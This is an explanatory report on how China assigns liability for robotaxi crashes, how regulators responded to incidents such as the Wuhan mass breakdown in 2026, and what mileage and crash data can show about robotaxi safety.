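A victim can also sue the maker or seller directly for product liability under the Civil Code. Legal Daily's *As Cars Get Smarter, Who Pays for the Risk at the Wheel?* (2026) quotes the lawyer Tian Yongwei, who explains that the victim only has to prove that the car had a defect that caused the crash, not that the maker was careless. This is called strict, or no-fault, liability.

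Proving a defect in driving software may be very hard. An engineer can see a jammed brake, but a neural network that recognised a pedestrian half a second late may look much the same as one that worked. The Product Quality Law has also long exempted manufacturers from liability for defects that science could not detect when the product went on the market. Lawyers can argue over which date applies to a car whose software changes every few weeks.

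### Shenzhen and Beijing

Under Shenzhen's 2022 regulation, if a car had a driver, the driver was liable for offences and compensation. The owner or manager was liable for both only if the car was fully autonomous (Level 5) and nobody was driving. If a defect had caused the crash, whoever paid could then recover the money from the maker or seller.

This did not suit Level 4 robotaxis, with or without a safety driver. A safety driver could be held liable for a software error, and no clear rule covered a car with nobody at the wheel.

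The July 2026 amendment sets a simpler rule for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles. If the automated driving system was off, the driver is responsible, and if it was on, the owner or manager is. According to the official rumour-refuting platform, this rule covers both traffic violations and accidents.

When a robotaxi crashes with nobody on board, the company that runs it is nearly always liable, so a victim knows whom to sue without learning who wrote the software. Liability is harder to determine when a remote safety officer was giving the car instructions. If the officer's command turned off the self-driving system, the officer might count as a driver, although the company would probably still have to pay for its employee's mistake.

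The city of Beijing could not have gone as far as Shenzhen. National law reserves the basic rules of civil liability to the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee, and Beijing lacks the special-economic-zone powers that let Shenzhen adapt national laws. Beijing's 2025 regulation deals mainly with roads, permits and supervision, and largely leaves compensation to national law. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi may therefore be able to cite a specific local rule in Shenzhen but only the general national rules in Beijing.

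### Offences, proof and insurance in the draft law

Under Article 97 of the draft, the vehicle's maker or importer would be held responsible for a traffic offence committed while the automated function was on. The unofficial English translation says the maker would "handle the matter", which may suggest that it deals with its own offence. According to the Beijing News (2026), the Chinese text requires the company to submit to the authorities' handling of the case.

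A maker that thinks the violation had nothing to do with the automated function would have to prove it, for example by showing that someone had tampered with the car. This reverses the usual rule that the authorities must prove who committed an offence. The reversal makes sense because the maker understands the system and holds most of the records.

Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, supports the change. In China Youth Daily's *First Major Revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law* (2026), Zheng argued that the existing rules are based on a human driver's conduct and fault, so officials can't apply them directly when the system is driving. Zheng also expects the rule to reassure buyers. That is a good argument for family cars with Level 3 automation, whose owners don't want to be fined for something the software did, but it matters less to robotaxi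 passengers, who were unlikely to be fined anyway.

The draft rule is also awkward for robotaxis because it holds the maker responsible, while Shenzhen holds the owner or manager responsible, and in this industry they are often different companies. A carmaker could be fined for a taxi that Pony.ai operates with its own driving software. The carmaker could hardly argue that the offence had nothing to do with the automated function, so it would have to recover the money under its contract with Pony.ai. For offences, the national rule would probably override Shenzhen's, unless the city may keep its own as a special-zone variation.

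The fines may be too small to matter. The Ministry of Public Security would lead the drafting of detailed measures for these offences, so nobody knows the amounts yet. If the police charged 200 yuan per violation and a software fault made a fleet break the same rule 1,000 times, the maker would pay 200,000 yuan. An order to suspend the system, which the draft also allows, would cost it far more.

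Article 99 of the draft would require automated vehicles to carry compulsory insurance, on terms set by the State Council. The draft also encourages makers, importers, owners and managers to buy commercial cover. For ordinary vehicles, compulsory premiums depend on violations and crashes. If the State Council kept this principle, it would have to decide whether to price each taxi on its own record or the fleet as a whole. Pricing the fleet makes more sense because the cars share software, so a mistake by one is evidence about all of them.

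Police investigating a crash could demand the car's data, and the maker would have to cooperate. Ji Xuehong, who directs a car-industry research centre at North China University of Technology, argued in National Business Daily (2026) that whoever holds more information should also carry more of the burden of proof when investigators establish responsibility. Article 97 does this for offences, but the draft would not ease the burden of proof for a victim who sues over a defect.

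### What the Supreme People's Court has settled

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court (2026) published its *Opinion on Lawfully Trying Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Unlike the draft law, it already applies. It guides judges but ranks below a formal judicial interpretation like the one on borrowed cars. The court noted that China still has no dedicated AI law, and said it had left some questions open because there was no consensus on them.

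Article 11, which covers automated cars, adds no new kind of liability. Courts must apply the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law, and must support claims against makers or sellers when a defect caused the harm. In a commentary reported by Yicai's *Understanding the Top Court's New Rules* (2026), the court's research staff say a judge first decides how much each side in the crash owes. Then, on the automated car's side, the judge asks what caused the crash and who should finally bear the cost.

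This order is good for victims because a pedestrian can win a claim against the motor vehicle side without waiting for the taxi company, the carmaker and a sensor supplier to settle which of them was at fault.

The opinion is more detailed on driver assistance. If the person at the wheel falls asleep and a defective system fails to give a warning, the victim can sue both the driver and the maker. Each pays a share, or an equal share if the court can't work out the proportions. Article 11 has no matching rule for automated driving. Zhang Li, who heads the law school at China University of Political Science and Law, told Yicai that this is mainly because there is no driver to share liability with. But Zhang did not rule out that people inside the car might have some duty to supervise it, and thought the court had little to generalise from while nearly all automated cars were still in trials.

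The court also allows judges to require makers, sellers or operators to hand over true and complete driving records, as far as the case requires, to find the cause of a crash. Because this includes operators, a robotaxi company can be ordered to provide records even if another company built the car. Under the general rules of civil evidence, a court may hold it against a party that refuses without good reason.

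### A worked example

Suppose a Level 4 taxi with nobody on board hits Ms Chen in Shenzhen in December 2026. She was crossing the road at night outside a crosswalk, and the taxi was speeding and braked late. Her losses come to 500,000 yuan.

The police investigate and issue a document that sets out the facts, the causes and each party's responsibility. They can base it on how the car drove, including its speed and when it braked, without explaining why the software behaved that way. They assign main responsibility to the car and secondary responsibility to Ms Chen.

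Compulsory insurance pays first. If it pays 150,000 yuan, 350,000 yuan of Ms Chen's losses remain. The court finds her 30 percent at fault, which leaves 245,000 yuan for the car's side to pay. Because the driving system was on, the taxi company owes this amount, and its commercial insurer pays if the policy covers it. Ms Chen receives 395,000 yuan and bears the other 105,000 herself. She has to prove her losses and that the car caused them. If the company wants to pay less, it has to produce evidence that she was at fault.

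If the police instead find no fault in how the car drove, the company owes at most 10 percent of what compulsory insurance leaves unpaid, and that insurance pays much less when the insured side has no responsibility. If it paid 20,000 yuan, Ms Chen could get no more than 68,000 in all. The finding on how the car drove makes a difference of 327,000 yuan to her, so she needs the records far more than a new theory of liability.

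After paying, the taxi company or its insurer can seek to recover the money from the carmaker, but has to prove that a defect caused the late braking. A faulty laser scanner would be good grounds for a claim, but a bad update that the taxi company wrote itself would not. An insurer that has paid a claim can normally sue whoever caused the loss in its customer's place. On 21 October 2026 the Beijing Financial Court, with the local financial regulator and the national insurance association, published an analysis of such recovery claims, which Legal Daily describes as one of three sore points. The title refers to predicting disputes, which suggests that courts have decided few of them.

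Ms Chen could also sue the carmaker herself, but she would have to prove the defect, and she can't be compensated twice for the same loss. She has little reason to do so while the taxi company is solvent and insured.

| | Shenzhen now | If the draft law passes unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the speeding? | The taxi company, as owner or manager | The carmaker, unless it proves the automated function had nothing to do with it |
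| Who pays Ms Chen first? | Compulsory insurance | The same, on terms the State Council has yet to write |
| Who pays the rest of her claim? | The taxi company or its commercial insurer | Probably the same, as the draft has no special rule |
| Who may recover, and from whom? | The company or its insurer, from the maker or seller | The same |
| What must they prove? | A defect that caused the crash | The same |

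### Who could go to prison

Under Chinese criminal law, drivers stay fully responsible after switching on driver assistance. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports on five guiding cases from February that set out this rule for courts. In one, a man surnamed Wang got drunk in September 2025, fitted a device that fooled the car's monitoring, and lay down to sleep in the passenger seat. The car drove for 20 minutes. According to Yicai, the court sentenced Wang to a month and a half in detention and fined him 4,000 yuan.

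None of this settles who is liable when a robotaxi crashes, because the person inside is a customer, not the driver. The main traffic crimes apply to people who break traffic rules, and scholars disagree about whether the manufacturer's staff can be treated as the driver.

Wei Chao (2024), in *Criminal Attribution for Crashes Involving Automated Vehicles*, argued that existing law is enough. On this view, if a design defect causes a fatal crash, the maker has breached its duty of care. Negligence doesn't require the maker to have foreseen the exact chain of events, so it can't excuse itself by saying that nobody understands the algorithm. The paper also argued that users are entitled to trust the system and should not face charges.

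Pi Yong's *On the Criminal Liability of Automated Vehicle Producers* took nearly the opposite view of present law, arguing that existing offences hardly fit makers, users or anyone else when the car drives itself. Pi proposed making the maker responsible for safety in both production and use, with criminal penalties in serious cases where it refuses to meet that responsibility.

Pi's proposal is easier to apply, because a prosecutor can prove that a company ignored an order to fix its software but may never prove which engineer should have foreseen a particular death. Wei's approach would reach dangerous designs that no official had noticed, but it could also make engineers afraid to work on them. In its September opinion, the court leans towards restraint, telling judges to treat innovative conduct in AI research and use with care. The nine articles in the draft law don't mention criminal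 liability.

### Is this the clearest liability system in the world?

The proposed Article 97 would make one company responsible, put the burden of proof on that company, and apply nationwide. To pass, it needs the votes of more than half the Standing Committee (Caixin, 2026). Even if it passes, the police ministry and the State Council would still have to write the detailed rules on offences and insurance, according to Legal Daily's summary.

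Today, Shenzhen's regulation applies only within that city, while ordinary law, as interpreted by the Supreme People's Court, applies nationwide. Together they make compensation fairly predictable, but they are less clear on how to prove defects and on criminal liability.

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act of 2018, if a listed self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and may then recover the money from whoever was responsible. China's rules usually lead to the same result, but a lawyer has to work it out from several texts.

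### Does strict liability make companies careful or slow?

The argument for holding the maker liable is that only the maker can redesign the system. A driver who pays for a software fault can only stop using the software. According to the court's commentary on its driver-assistance rule, letting victims sue the driver and the maker together will push companies to improve safety.

However, lawyers and companies fear that heavy liability will discourage development. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University said in CCTV News' *AI Disputes Now Have a Judicial "Yardstick"* (2026) that this worry caused the most argument while the opinion was being drafted. Shen said that AI developers who are not at fault need not fear liability. The opinion does make fault the default requirement for AI liability, but cars are an exception because a maker must pay for a defect whether or not it was careless.

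How much a company would change its behaviour depends on how much it would have to pay. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has one crash like Ms Chen's every million kilometres, and the company pays the full cost through its insurance premiums. The crashes would then cost it about 0.4 yuan per kilometre, which is unlikely to stop a company from running a taxi service.

A company with 1,000 cars, each driving 200 km a day, would save about 14 million yuan a year in compensation by halving its crash rate. With 500,000 cars, it would save about 7 billion. Compensation therefore gives companies little incentive to prevent crashes during the trial stage, when the software is least proven, but a strong one once fleets are large. For now, companies have more to fear from losing a permit than from paying compensation.

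Heavier liability also gives the company more to gain from missing or incomplete crash records. Victims like Ms Chen would probably benefit less from a stricter standard of liability than from recorders that the company can't edit and judges who are willing to make it hand over the data and to penalise it for any gaps.

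## What regulators did after crashes and breakdowns

Chinese officials have frozen new robotaxi permits at least twice, in late 2024 and in the spring of 2026. Neither freeze followed a fatal robotaxi crash. After a fatal crash involving a private car with driver assistance, officials tightened the rules but let sales continue.

| Case | Trigger | Response | Length | What officials published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
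| Wuhan, 2024 | Protests over taxi drivers' jobs, after complaints about traffic | Freeze on new permits | Several months | Apparently nothing |
| Anhui, March 2025 | Three deaths in a Xiaomi car with driver assistance on | Limits on advertising and testing, a recall, a mandatory standard | Lasting rules | The rules and the recall |
| Zhuzhou, December 2025 | A robotaxi hit two pedestrians | Suspension of one company's local service | No restart date | Confirmation of the suspension |
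| Wuhan, March 2026 | About 100 robotaxis stopped in traffic | Local suspension, nationwide checks, freeze on new Level 4 permits | About three months for the freeze, longer in Wuhan | A police statement and news of the checks |

### Protests in Wuhan and the freeze of 2024

Baidu began driverless commercial rides in Wuhan in August 2022, according to Huxiu's *Can the Wuhan Robotaxi Model Go National?* (2026). The city became the company's biggest testing ground partly because local officials were more relaxed than those elsewhere, according to a Bloomberg story in Fortune (2024). Wuhan was also a hard place to drive, since rivers split it into three parts and its drivers have a reputation for ignoring traffic rules.

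By July 2024, Wuhan residents had left 324 messages about Apollo Go on the city's public message board, according to the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost. They described cars that stood still at green lights, got stuck halfway through a turn or drove into the middle of a junction on red. The authorities in Wuhan's Economic Development Zone replied to such complaints that the cars were test vehicles that the company was still adjusting, and that the traffic police would regularly raise problems with the company.

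On 7 July a robotaxi set off on a green light and hit a pedestrian who was reportedly crossing on red, causing minor injuries. Several cars stalled and blocked traffic the same month, and a map fault interrupted the service in August, according to Consumer Daily's *Users Find Apollo Go Cars Available in Parts of Wuhan* (2026).

Residents also protested because they feared taxi drivers would lose their jobs. A Bloomberg story in The Star says regulators froze approvals late in 2024 to calm the public and began issuing permits again in early 2025. Claims Journal also reported a halt to test permits but in October 2025 described their resumption as recent, so it is unclear when the halt ended.

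The link to jobs is plausible, but it comes from one news agency, Bloomberg, and by then officials had also faced two years of traffic complaints. If Bloomberg is right, officials stopped the growth of an industry they were promoting because people were angry, and the cars' safety may have had little to do with it.

### The Xiaomi crash and the rules for driver assistance

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric sedan crashed on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. According to a timeline Xiaomi published within days, the car was travelling at 116 km/h in a Level 2 navigation-assisted mode when it came to a stretch where roadworks had closed the lane. It warned of an obstacle and began to slow down. The driver took over, but within seconds of the warning the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h.

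In April MIIT called in the carmakers and told them to stop exaggerating in advertisements what their systems could do, and to test software properly before releasing it. The ban on unregulated public testing that Sidley described was part of the same tightening of rules. In September Xiaomi recalled more than 116,000 SU7s to correct the expressway function with a software update, and MIIT published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems.

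The ministry announced the final version, GB 47955-2026, on 2 July 2026. According to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026), it covers systems that steer in one lane, change lanes or follow a navigation route, and its requirements include data recording and user training. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, 21 months after the crash.

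Officials never stopped the sale of cars with driver assistance, although the technology was involved in three deaths and robotaxis had caused only minor injuries. One reason is that robotaxi companies need new permits to expand, so officials can stop their growth by not issuing any. Millions of private owners already had driver assistance, and changing their cars required recalls and standards, which take longer. Another reason is that a Level 2 car had a driver who could be blamed.

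### Two pedestrians in Zhuzhou

Hello, a company best known for shared bicycles, began trial robotaxi rides in Zhuzhou, Hunan province, in August 2025. In November, one of its cars did not stop immediately after a collision, according to Consumer Daily. The trial seems to have continued afterward.

On 6 December another Hello car hit two people near a pedestrian crossing. One was trapped under the car until bystanders and police lifted it, and both went to hospital. The city suspended the service. Police collected evidence from the company and commissioned technical tests on the car, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu, which lists Baidu as a developer of the system involved. A city hotline later confirmed the suspension and gave no date for the service's return.

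This injury was much worse than any in Wuhan, but the response was much narrower. Zhuzhou stopped one company from operating there. Robotaxis in other cities kept running, and there were no reports of a national permit freeze.

### The Wuhan breakdown of 31 March 2026

Wuhan's police began getting calls about stopped Apollo Go robotaxis at 8:57 p.m. on a Tuesday, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some had stopped on the city's ring roads and elevated expressways, and other vehicles ran into several of them. Early the next morning the police said that nobody was hurt and that the cause was probably a system failure.

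The police statement did not give the number of cars. The usual figure of at least 100 comes from a traffic officer in a video by the Shanghai outlet The Paper, according to a Reuters story on GDN Online. ifeng's *Apollo Go's Hundred Days Off the Road in Wuhan* (2026) gave a figure of 80 to 100, and Carscoops reported as many as 200.

Passengers' experiences depended on where they were. One told the Chinese outlet Red Star News that his car turned a corner and stopped. A message on the screen told him to stay in his seat and that help would come within five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the emergency button, reached customer service in about ten seconds, opened the door and walked away.

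Getting out was much more dangerous on an elevated road. A 26-year-old livestreamer called customer service more than a dozen times over 30 minutes before he got through and was told to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who found someone to drive the car to a safe place (Insurance Journal, *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers*, 2026). Another passenger, Lu Guanggu, got stuck on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road on a trip that normally takes about 20 minutes (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026). ifeng described a passenger who spent nearly two hours on a viaduct and could not get help through either the emergency button or the back-seat phone.

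The doors did open. According to the traffic officer, some passengers hesitated to get out because of the heavy traffic.

#### When a hundred cars stop at once

It makes sense for a robotaxi to stop when its system can't determine whether it is fit to drive. If only one car stops, other drivers go around it and the company sends someone to fetch it. But a stop that is right for one car can endanger a city's traffic when dozens of cars stop together, according to the South Korean newspaper ETNews's *Wuhan's Mass Robotaxi Stoppage* (2026), which cites the Chinese outlet 36Kr.

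If a company has 1,000 cars on the road and each breaks down once in 1,000 hours of driving, it has about one breakdown an hour. Two crews can usually cope if each car takes half an hour to remove. But if a shared fault stops 100 cars at once, two crews need 25 hours to clear them. Twenty crews would still need two and a half hours, and they would have to drive through the jams the cars had caused. Similarly, a call centre that can handle one stranded passenger at a time would leave nearly all of the hundred waiting.

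A low crash rate won't reveal this problem, because a fleet can drive millions of kilometres without a collision and still depend on one server. Hu writes in *Robotaxis are autonomous taxis* that one broken robotaxi is a product problem, while a hundred stopped in traffic begin to look like an infrastructure problem.

The Wuhan breakdown was the second mass robotaxi failure in less than four months, according to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026). In the first, in December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and a number of Waymo cars stalled. In Wuhan, the police instead suspected the company's own system.

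#### Two accounts of the cause

ifeng reported in July that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, and that this triggered their minimal-risk response, which was to stop where they were. Carscoops relayed a different account from an unnamed source: Baidu's engineers had sent a command telling the cars to stop and collect data on the spot. The police have confirmed neither.

Each account calls for a different fix. If the cars lost their connection, their cameras and software presumably still worked, and they could have driven themselves to the next exit or a wide shoulder. GB 44721-2026 deals with lost connections. But if engineers stopped the cars, better offline behaviour would not have helped, because the cars were online and following commands. Baidu would instead need to limit who can send a command to the whole fleet, and send such commands to a few cars at a time.

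On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau told reporters that investigators were looking for the root cause and that the city would publish their findings. In September Consumer Daily found that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. Neither Baidu nor the city appears to have disclosed this by early December. After a crash that killed three people, Xiaomi published its account within days. It had more reason to, since its timeline showed that a person had taken over before the impact.

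Other companies lose the most from this silence. Pony.ai and WeRide also run fleets from control centres, and they can't check their own systems for Baidu's mistake if they don't know what it was. Officials may have told them privately, but passengers can't know whether they did.

On 18 August, Baidu updated the risk notice in Apollo Go's booking app. The notice now describes the technology as still in testing, lists network failures, power cuts and hacking as known risks, and treats anyone who orders a ride as having accepted them. Under China's Civil Code, a contract can't exclude liability for injuring the other party, so the notice would not protect Baidu if a passenger were hurt. But it could make it harder for a passenger stuck on a viaduct for two hours to claim compensation for the lost time.

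### The national freeze and its end

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan. It also stopped service in Dongguan, a city in Guangdong where nothing had gone wrong, to carry out safety drills and inspect its cars, according to Hu.

On 14 April the three ministries held their meeting with local officials. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), the departments involved were MIIT's first department for equipment industries, the police ministry's traffic bureau and the transport ministry's department for transport services. These offices handle automated vehicles day to day, so this was a working-level meeting. Carscoops, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that the three ministries and the Cyberspace Administration also met eight of the largest automated driving companies and demanded that they carry out a "comprehensive self-inspection".

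The government publicised its instructions to local authorities. According to Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026), they were to assess themselves in light of recent safety events, supervise the whole testing process more closely and improve their emergency response. The report does not mention permits. No ministry appears to have announced the freeze that Bloomberg reported on 29 April, or its end.

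With an unannounced freeze, officials don't have to cite a law, set a deadline or say what a company must do to get its next permit, and they can make exceptions without explaining them. Companies can hardly appeal an unpublished decision, and outsiders can tell when the freeze starts or ends only by watching for new permits.

The first clear sign that the permit freeze was ending came on 21 July, when Momenta, a Chinese maker of driving software, announced that its robotaxi unit had permission for road tests in Shenzhen (Gasgoo, 2026, *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License*). Two days later, the French site Numerama reported that permits were back after several months (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) also linked Momenta's permit to the end of the freeze and described the return as gradual.

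So the freeze lasted at most 16 weeks from the breakdown, and about 12 weeks from the day Bloomberg reported it. Hu had expected the freeze to set the industry back perhaps a year or more. Some of the delay probably continued after the freeze ended. Momenta's permit covered only road tests, and Xpeng's Guangzhou licence came three months later. Pony.ai said in April that its preparations in Changsha were going to plan, but its new test permits there were not reported until December.

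Companies that already had permits kept operating. WeRide told Reuters that its Chinese services, which cover more than 1,000 square kilometres, were running normally, according to The Standard. Baidu grew elsewhere. Its driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, and by October it was present in 30 cities worldwide, up from 26 at the end of 2025. Huxiu points out that Baidu has not published its fleet size in Shenzhen, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the growth in orders came from adding cars.

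### Has Wuhan reopened?

The halt has lasted much longer in Wuhan itself. Most of the cars were still parked under covers in out-of-the-way lots in July, according to ifeng.

On 3 August people could again order rides in three districts, the Economic Development Zone, Caidian and Hanyang, according to a local outlet's report relayed in ifeng's *Baidu's Apollo Go Reportedly Resumes Service in Wuhan* (2026). Consumer Daily found that users in the development zone got cars, while some in Caidian could place an order but waited a long time without getting one. It described all three districts as suburban, which is true of Caidian but not of Hanyang, one of the three old towns that make up Wuhan. China Services Info's *ICV testing roads connect Hanyang with Hankou* (2023), an official page, counts Hanyang among the central districts. Even so, the reopened roads were mostly simpler ones, away from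 the busiest shopping areas.

The latest news is from November, when local officials told a resident that Apollo Go was doing road tests in the development zone to prepare for resuming commercial trial service in batches, according to Huxiu. This seems to conflict with a reopening in August, because road tests don't carry the public. Either the August rides were not a formal return to commercial service, or Baidu had stopped some of them again. There is no sign that service has resumed in the busy centre, in Hankou and Wuchang across the river from Hanyang.

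Eight months is a long time to restrict robotaxis in the city where Baidu said in August 2025 that its cars were breaking even, meaning each car's fares covered its direct running costs. The restriction is the strongest evidence in these cases that officials will let a leading Chinese company lose money over a failure that injured nobody.

### Safety, public order or reputation

Officials seem to consider more than injuries in their responses. They closed one service in Zhuzhou after a crash put two people in hospital, but stopped the whole industry's expansion after a breakdown that hurt nobody.

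Concern for safety can still explain this. A collision may be weak evidence about other companies' cars, but a breakdown caused by a shared system could happen to any company with a control centre. The instructions of 14 April fit this explanation, since they dealt with supervision and emergency response. It fits less well with the fact that the other fleets kept running. If officials feared that Pony.ai's cars might also stop on an expressway, a ban on adding new ones did nothing about the hundreds already in service. The ban only kept the risk from growing, which is a reasonable but fairly mild form of caution.

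Fear of public anger explains the timing of both freezes better. In 2024 people protested about jobs, and in 2026 stalled cars blocked main roads while passengers posted videos of themselves stuck inside. Bloomberg's story in April described the government as trying to balance safety and public resentment of job losses to AI against its wish to build up the industry. Fear of public anger would also explain why Zhuzhou drew less of a response, since the victims there suffered more but the city's traffic didn't stop.

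Officials may also want to protect the industry's reputation, which would explain the unannounced freeze, the missing findings and the quiet return in August. MIIT and five other agencies had already shown similar concern for carmakers in September 2025, when they began a three-month campaign against online misconduct that targeted both false advertising by carmakers and malicious attacks on them.

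Yet the authorities did not hide the breakdown. The police issued a statement within hours, a traffic officer gave a number on camera, and Chinese outlets such as Jiemian and Red Star News interviewed passengers. Censors may have removed individual posts, which is hard to detect from outside. But the public never learned why the cars had stopped. Such secrecy is routine in Chinese administration, so it doesn't prove that anyone set out to protect Baidu.

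Concern for public order probably best explains when officials act, and concern for safety probably best explains much of what they then ask companies to do. If officials worry mainly about disorder, they would react strongly to another traffic jam and weakly to a fault that kills one person at a time on quiet roads.

These four cases are a small, non-random sample. Both freezes became known through unnamed sources or reports after the event, so there may have been others that never became public. Failures that officials ignored are even less likely to have been reported.

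The cases show that Beijing will sometimes hold back a technology it is promoting. They are much weaker evidence of how it handles risks that have not yet caused visible harm, because every response came after the harm, and usually after a warning. Wuhan's residents were complaining about stalled robotaxis in 2024, and officials passed the complaints to the company. A month before the crash in Zhuzhou, Hello's car failed to stop after a collision. Events in San Francisco in December 2025 had shown that a whole fleet could stall at once, but officials still let Baidu run driverless cars on Wuhan's expressways.

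The first draft of GB 44721-2026 predates the breakdown, which makes it better evidence of foresight than rules written afterward. But the people who drafted it could draw on years of crashes and stalled cars in China and abroad, so even this draft is evidence of how Chinese officials treat a risk they have already seen on a small scale.

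## What the mileage and crash records show

News reports of crashes and breakdowns can't show how dangerous robotaxis are on an ordinary day. Measuring that requires a crash rate, the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. Baidu reports the distance in its results but not the number of crashes.

### Why Baidu's mileage exceeds China's

In November 2026, Xinhua published a national total of 220 million kilometres of "cumulative testing" by intelligent connected vehicles of all kinds. Baidu (2026) alone reported more in its results for the second quarter of 2026, with over 350 million kilometres of automated driving by its fleets, over 240 million of them fully driverless. According to a footnote, Baidu's operating data are unaudited. *Baidu Q3 Results* (Yang, 2026) reports that the total had passed 390 million by 31 October, but its summary gives no new driverless figure.

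Xinhua does not define "testing" or explain the gap, which is at least 130 million kilometres before counting any other company's driving. Baidu's total includes driving abroad, but probably far too little to explain the gap. For comparison, Pony.ai's service in Zagreb covered just over 200,000 kilometres in its first seven months. More likely, the national figure leaves out paid rides because officials count them as transport rather than testing.

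The driverless share of Baidu's mileage has grown quickly. By November 2025 its cars had driven 240 million kilometres, 140 million of them driverless. They added 110 million kilometres by August 2026, about 100 million of them driverless.

Simulated driving doesn't belong in any of these totals. Baidu's new simulator, Apollo World, can generate up to 100,000 kilometres a day, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Simulation is useful for rehearsing rare events, but it can't establish how often real cyclists get hurt. Baidu's real cars also drive further, covering about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, or roughly 370,000 a day.

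### Fleets and rides

Pony.ai and WeRide, both listed companies, publish their worldwide fleet sizes in *Unaudited Financial Results for the Quarter Ended 30 September 2026* (2026) and *Unaudited Financial Results for the Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), respectively. Huxiu notes that Baidu doesn't publish its fleet size. Waymo's software recall in December 2025 covered just over 3,000 cars, and the company gave its weekly rides when it announced new funding in February 2026. Both figures are probably well out of date, because Waymo has been growing fast.

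| Company | Robotaxis | Rides |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu (Apollo Go) | Not published | 3.4 million driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025; over 300,000 in the best week |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 worldwide, September 2026 | 23 per car per day in Shenzhen, February 2026 |
| WeRide | Over 2,300 worldwide, October 2026, about 600 of them in the Middle East | 21 per car per day in China |
| Waymo | Just over 3,000, December 2025 | Over 400,000 a week, February 2026 |

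Baidu's mileage gives a rough estimate of its fleet size. Driving 370,000 kilometres a day would take about 1,850 cars at 200 kilometres each, or about 1,230 at 300 kilometres each. Farrah's figure of about 1,700 falls within that range. So Baidu may have fewer cars than either of its main Chinese rivals, even though it has long been the largest operator by rides.

Baidu's ride numbers also show how much the Wuhan breakdown reduced its service. Baidu had provided over 20 million rides by February 2026, according to its filing for the last quarter of 2025. Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), an automated digest, puts the total in August at over 23 million. That is about 3 million rides in six months, fewer than Baidu had provided in the previous quarter alone. The robotaxi section of Baidu's second-quarter results gives kilometres and cities but not the number of rides.

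Outdated figures still circulate. In October 2026 TMTPost's *Apollo Go Hits 250,000 Orders a Week* reported 17 million rides in total, a number Baidu had passed months earlier. The same article cites a count by China's transport ministry of 1.047 billion ride-hailing orders in a single month, or about 34 million a day. Baidu's orders in its best week were less than one percent of that daily figure.

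### What Chinese companies say about safety

On 17 November 2026 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told a business summit in Shenzhen that robotaxis are roughly ten times safer than human drivers. Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately...* (2026) includes no crash count and doesn't specify which drivers or types of crash he meant. Baidu called its safety record "outstanding" in its August results, also without giving a number.

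The public knows about crashes such as those in Wuhan and Zhuzhou mainly through the police, the press and people with phones. Officials receive live data from cars on trial permits, so they may be able to calculate a crash rate, but outsiders can't.

Pony.ai has published the price of its insurance, which is better evidence than a chief executive's speech because insurers see the claims and lose money if they misjudge them. After the latest renewal, insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40 percent as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50 percent in 2025. If premiums followed claims exactly, claims for a Pony.ai car would also cost its insurer about 40 percent as much as those for an ordinary taxi.

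That is a good result, but far short of ten times, and it comes from a different company. The real difference could be larger, because part of any premium covers the insurer's own costs. It could be smaller if the insurer cut its price to win a fast-growing customer.

### What outsiders can check in America

In 2021 the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. It has published the reports, so anyone can count Waymo's crashes. The reports don't include the distance each fleet drove, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Peña's proposal for a national database of crashes and mileage would make other companies publish theirs too.

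*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo's reported crashes on driverless trips in four cities with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for where Waymo's cars drive. Waymo's rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 85 percent lower. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 39 to 99 percent, because serious crashes are rare even over 91 million kilometres.

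Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) used insurance claims instead, in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* Waymo had two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles (about 41 million kilometres). Human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance, based on records from the insurer Swiss Re.

Waymo employees worked on both studies, so neither is independent. But Waymo can't easily hide crashes it had to report to the government, and a sceptic can redo the crash study with a different group of human drivers. Li's "ten times" claim is about as strong as either study's, but Li gave no analysis that a sceptic could redo.

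### What 240 million kilometres can prove

Even a record of no deaths in 240 million driverless kilometres would not prove that Baidu's cars are as safe as human drivers. Baidu did not say in its August results that its cars had killed nobody.

If deaths happen at random at a rate of *r* per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in *N* kilometres is e^(−rN). This chance falls to 5 percent when *rN* is about 3. The highest death rate that still fits a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is therefore about 3/*N*:

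3 ÷ 240 million km = 1.25 deaths per 100 million km

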